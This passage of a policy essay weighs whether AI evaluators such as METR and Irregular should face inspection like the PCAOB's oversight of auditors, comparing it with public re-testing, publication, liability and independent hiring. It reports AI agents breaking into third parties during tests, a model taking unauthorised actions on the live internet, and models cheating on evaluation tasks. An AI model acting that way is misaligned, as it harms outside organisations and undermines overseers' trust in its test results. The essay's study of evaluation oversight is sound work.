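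#### A standard to judge it by

PCAOB inspections seem to work best when an auditor has skipped a definite test, and less well on matters of judgment such as loan-loss estimates. AI evaluation has few definite tests. Brundage and colleagues recommend checking evaluators' work against the AEF-1 standard, which covers the evaluator's identity, the scope of the work, and limits on access and publication. An evaluator could comply with AEF-1 and still use any of METR's three methods of scoring cheating.

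A detailed standard would also age quickly. METR estimated a time horizon of 75 to 350 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an earlier OpenAI model, but its method gave no usable estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* describes AI systems as evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. By comparison, QC 1000 will take effect 31 months after the PCAOB adopted it.

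Brundage and colleagues warn that rigid standards turn into box-ticking, while loose ones let developers shop for a lenient evaluator. They want durable goals but practices that can change. An inspector could begin with a few rules that should last, such as requiring evaluators to test the environment's isolation, choose the scoring rule before seeing results, and label figures that the developer supplied. Under these rules, Irregular would have received a finding and METR probably would not have.

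#### Skill and permission

China granted the PCAOB access only when Chinese companies faced a trading ban. An AI inspector would need the developer's consent as well as the evaluator's, because the evaluator's files contain the developer's secrets. METR (2026), for example, sorts the data it holds into four levels by sensitivity. The top level includes information on how developers design and train models, and the second includes results from unreleased models.

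METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR says OpenAI's review did not change METR's conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". An agreement like this would presumably stop METR from showing an inspector the full file.

Developers sometimes let outsiders examine their records. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, worked at OpenAI for six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Anthropic has promised METR at least eight weeks to investigate the break-ins, with wide access to transcripts and staff. Such access is therefore practical,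 but a developer that grants it voluntarily can refuse next time.

Finding skilled inspectors may be harder. When a developer that works with both METR and Irregular invites METR to investigate tests that Irregular built, the arrangement resembles the peer review that failed to catch Andersen's problems. An official inspector would be more independent but would have to recruit largely from the evaluators and developers, which employ many of the people who understand the work.

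#### The chance of inspection

The PCAOB inspects only a small share of audits, yet foreign auditors improved when they faced just the threat of inspection. There are so few AI evaluators that an inspector could probably review every important evaluation. If ten evaluators each tested ten frontier models a year (invented figures), there would be 100 files, far fewer than the PCAOB's inspectors open annually. If every file were inspected, evaluators could not count on any being skipped, and a team that had just passed would have no reason to relax.

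AI inspectors would have to publish faster than the PCAOB, however, or they would often be reporting on models that developers had already replaced.

The small number of AI evaluators would also make the effect of inspection hard to measure. Studies of the PCAOB compare thousands of companies, and no statistical method could get similar precision from ten evaluators.

#### The cost of a finding

Evidence is mixed on whether American companies leave an auditor after a bad inspection report. The consequences of Irregular's fault were clearer. OpenAI reported that Irregular had paused the evaluations and begun repairs. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on the day it found the first signs, and has since set requirements that outside testers must meet before running unreleased models without the usual safeguards.

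The developers had a strong reason to act because their models were in the news for hacking third parties. They would have much less reason to punish an evaluator that made a release easier by overlooking a dangerous ability. An inspector would help most when the evaluator's mistake benefits its client.

An inspector might be unable to impose a severe penalty on an evaluator that several developers rely on. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) describes Irregular as a startup that top AI labs trusted to evaluate their most advanced systems. If an inspector had withdrawn Irregular's accreditation, four large developers would have lost the same tester. The SEC had a similar problem when it tried to suspend the Big Four's Chinese affiliates. Barring an evaluator from taking new clients would be easier to enforce.

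#### Political pressure

The SEC has replaced the PCAOB's leadership after each recent change of party in the White House, and enforcement fell sharply after July 2025. An AI inspector would probably be more exposed to political and industry pressure. Thousands of issuers share the PCAOB's fee, but if six developers split the cost of an AI inspector equally, each would pay about 17% of the inspector's budget. Unlike most audit firms, the developers are also central to governments' economic and military plans.

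The voluntary White House accord provides no legal basis for an inspector. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though she runs a firm that sells AI assurance. The premise that inspection would discipline AI evaluators is the weakest of the seven, and the evidence for doubting it comes entirely from the PCAOB.

#### Better testing or more paper

After inspectors criticized their work, American auditors worked more hours and their clients later restated their financial statements less often, but auditors also admitted to box-ticking. AI evaluators would find it harder to replace testing with paperwork, because an inspector could re-run part of the test.

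Evaluators could still favour short tasks because these give stable scores. Long tasks matter most for judging advanced models, but METR ran out of usable data on them. If inspectors criticised wide confidence intervals, evaluators might drop the long tasks, or publish the 11.3-hour figure and omit the other two. Inspectors should therefore never treat an honest statement of uncertainty as a deficiency.

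It would also be hard to tell whether evaluators had improved, because AI has no equivalent of restatements. An inspector could create a partial substitute by asking a developer to prepare copies of a model with known hidden abilities and counting how many of those abilities evaluators find. If evaluators found 60% before inspections began and 90% afterwards, their testing would have improved, at least for abilities of that kind. Agreement between two evaluators is weaker evidence, because both may have the same blind spot.

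### Inspection and its alternatives

The table applies inspection and four alternatives to the two cases.

| | Irregular's open network | METR's uncertain estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting the evaluator | Could find the fault before any harm | Could question the conclusion but not settle the number |
| Re-running tests at a public institute | Would miss a fault in Irregular's own network | Would meet the same scoring problem |
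| Publishing full records | Outsiders might find the break-ins afterwards | Outsiders could rescore the cheating |
| Liability | Gives the evaluator a reason to test its network | Little effect, because a loss would be hard to prove |
| Someone else choosing the evaluator | Little effect on an honest mistake | Could remove OpenAI's right to block conclusions |

#### Re-running tests at a public institute

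A second test checks the result directly, which an inspector reading files cannot do. It is useful when a developer might be hiding a weakness or an evaluator might be lenient. But public testers make mistakes too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* notes that the UK AI Security Institute reported an incident of its own on August 4, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the institute had deliberately given it access.

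Raji and colleagues give the older example of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which regularly tested facial recognition software but for years did not measure differences between demographic groups. After outside researchers exposed the problem, the public learned that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men. Public institutes therefore also need somebody to check their methods.

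#### Publishing full records

Publication lets anyone inspect an evaluation and requires no new agency. Anthropic released the transcript of the booby-trapped package so that others could build on its analysis. In METR's case, outside researchers could have examined each attempt and argued about which ones were cheating.

The most important records often should not be published. Anthropic held back other transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked. Test questions about biological weapons may be dangerous in themselves, and developers could train new models on any published questions, which would spoil the test. Publication works well for METR's two least sensitive levels of data but poorly for unreleased models.

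#### Liability

If Irregular had to pay for the damage its tests caused, it would have a strong reason to check its network, but The Record reported in August that the question of legal liability remained open. Victims of a break-in can show what they lost, whereas nobody could easily show a loss from an inaccurate time horizon.

Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators have far less money than developers and could face damages out of proportion to their fees, so they might refuse to test the riskiest systems. A developer could also sue an evaluator over an honest but unfavourable report. The researchers suggest a legal "safe harbor" for evaluators who follow best practice, and an inspector could decide who qualifies.

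According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, one of the state's new laws lets an audit help reduce a company's liability for harm caused by its AI. Because a favourable report could save them money, developers have another reason to look for a lenient auditor. The state will require registered auditors to keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, so an inspector could review them if the state ever appointed one.

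#### Letting someone else choose the evaluator

Paying evaluators from a common pool, as in the environmental trial that Raji and colleagues cite, removes a reason to be lenient, whereas inspection only counteracts it. A government or insurer that hired METR could also insist on a contract that gives the developer no veto over METR's conclusions. But Irregular's fault was a mistake unrelated to pleasing a client, so a different payer would not have prevented it. Someone would still need to check whether the chosen evaluator was competent.

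### The case for and the case against

The best evidence for inspection from within AI comes from Anthropic's fourth break-in. Anthropic's own search in July missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Staff found them in August while gathering records for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. Preparing for an outside reader exposed an error in the internal review. Audit teams similarly put more work into a file when they expect their firm to review it. One incident proves little, but this evidence does not depend on the analogy with accounting.

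Supporters can add that every alternative to inspection would have left Irregular's network untested or relied on the threat of a lawsuit to get it tested. With so few evaluators, inspecting all of them would be cheap.

Opponents can reply that inspection might raise trust in AI evaluations faster than it improves them. The share-price evidence on the PCAOB leaves open the same possibility for audits. An official inspector could lead lawmakers to rely on measurements that no evaluator yet knows how to make. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026), by the digital rights group CDT, warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than it protects people.

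Accurate evaluations also have no effect if developers ignore them. Miranda Bogen of the same group argues that outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). She cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation, so her argument is also partly an inference from other industries.

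Inspection would also take scarce experts away from evaluation. If 100 people can evaluate frontier models well and 20 of them become inspectors, the other 80 would have to become 25% more effective to make up the loss. Few of the effects found for PCAOB inspections are large enough to make that likely.

This objection applies strongly to an inspector who tries to grade evaluators' scientific methods, but much less to one who checks whether the network is closed, whether the settings are on file and where each figure came from. Those checks don't require leading AI researchers. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told the Bloomberg event that the repair was "very straightforward" and took less than a day. An ordinary network engineer could probably have found the fault as quickly.
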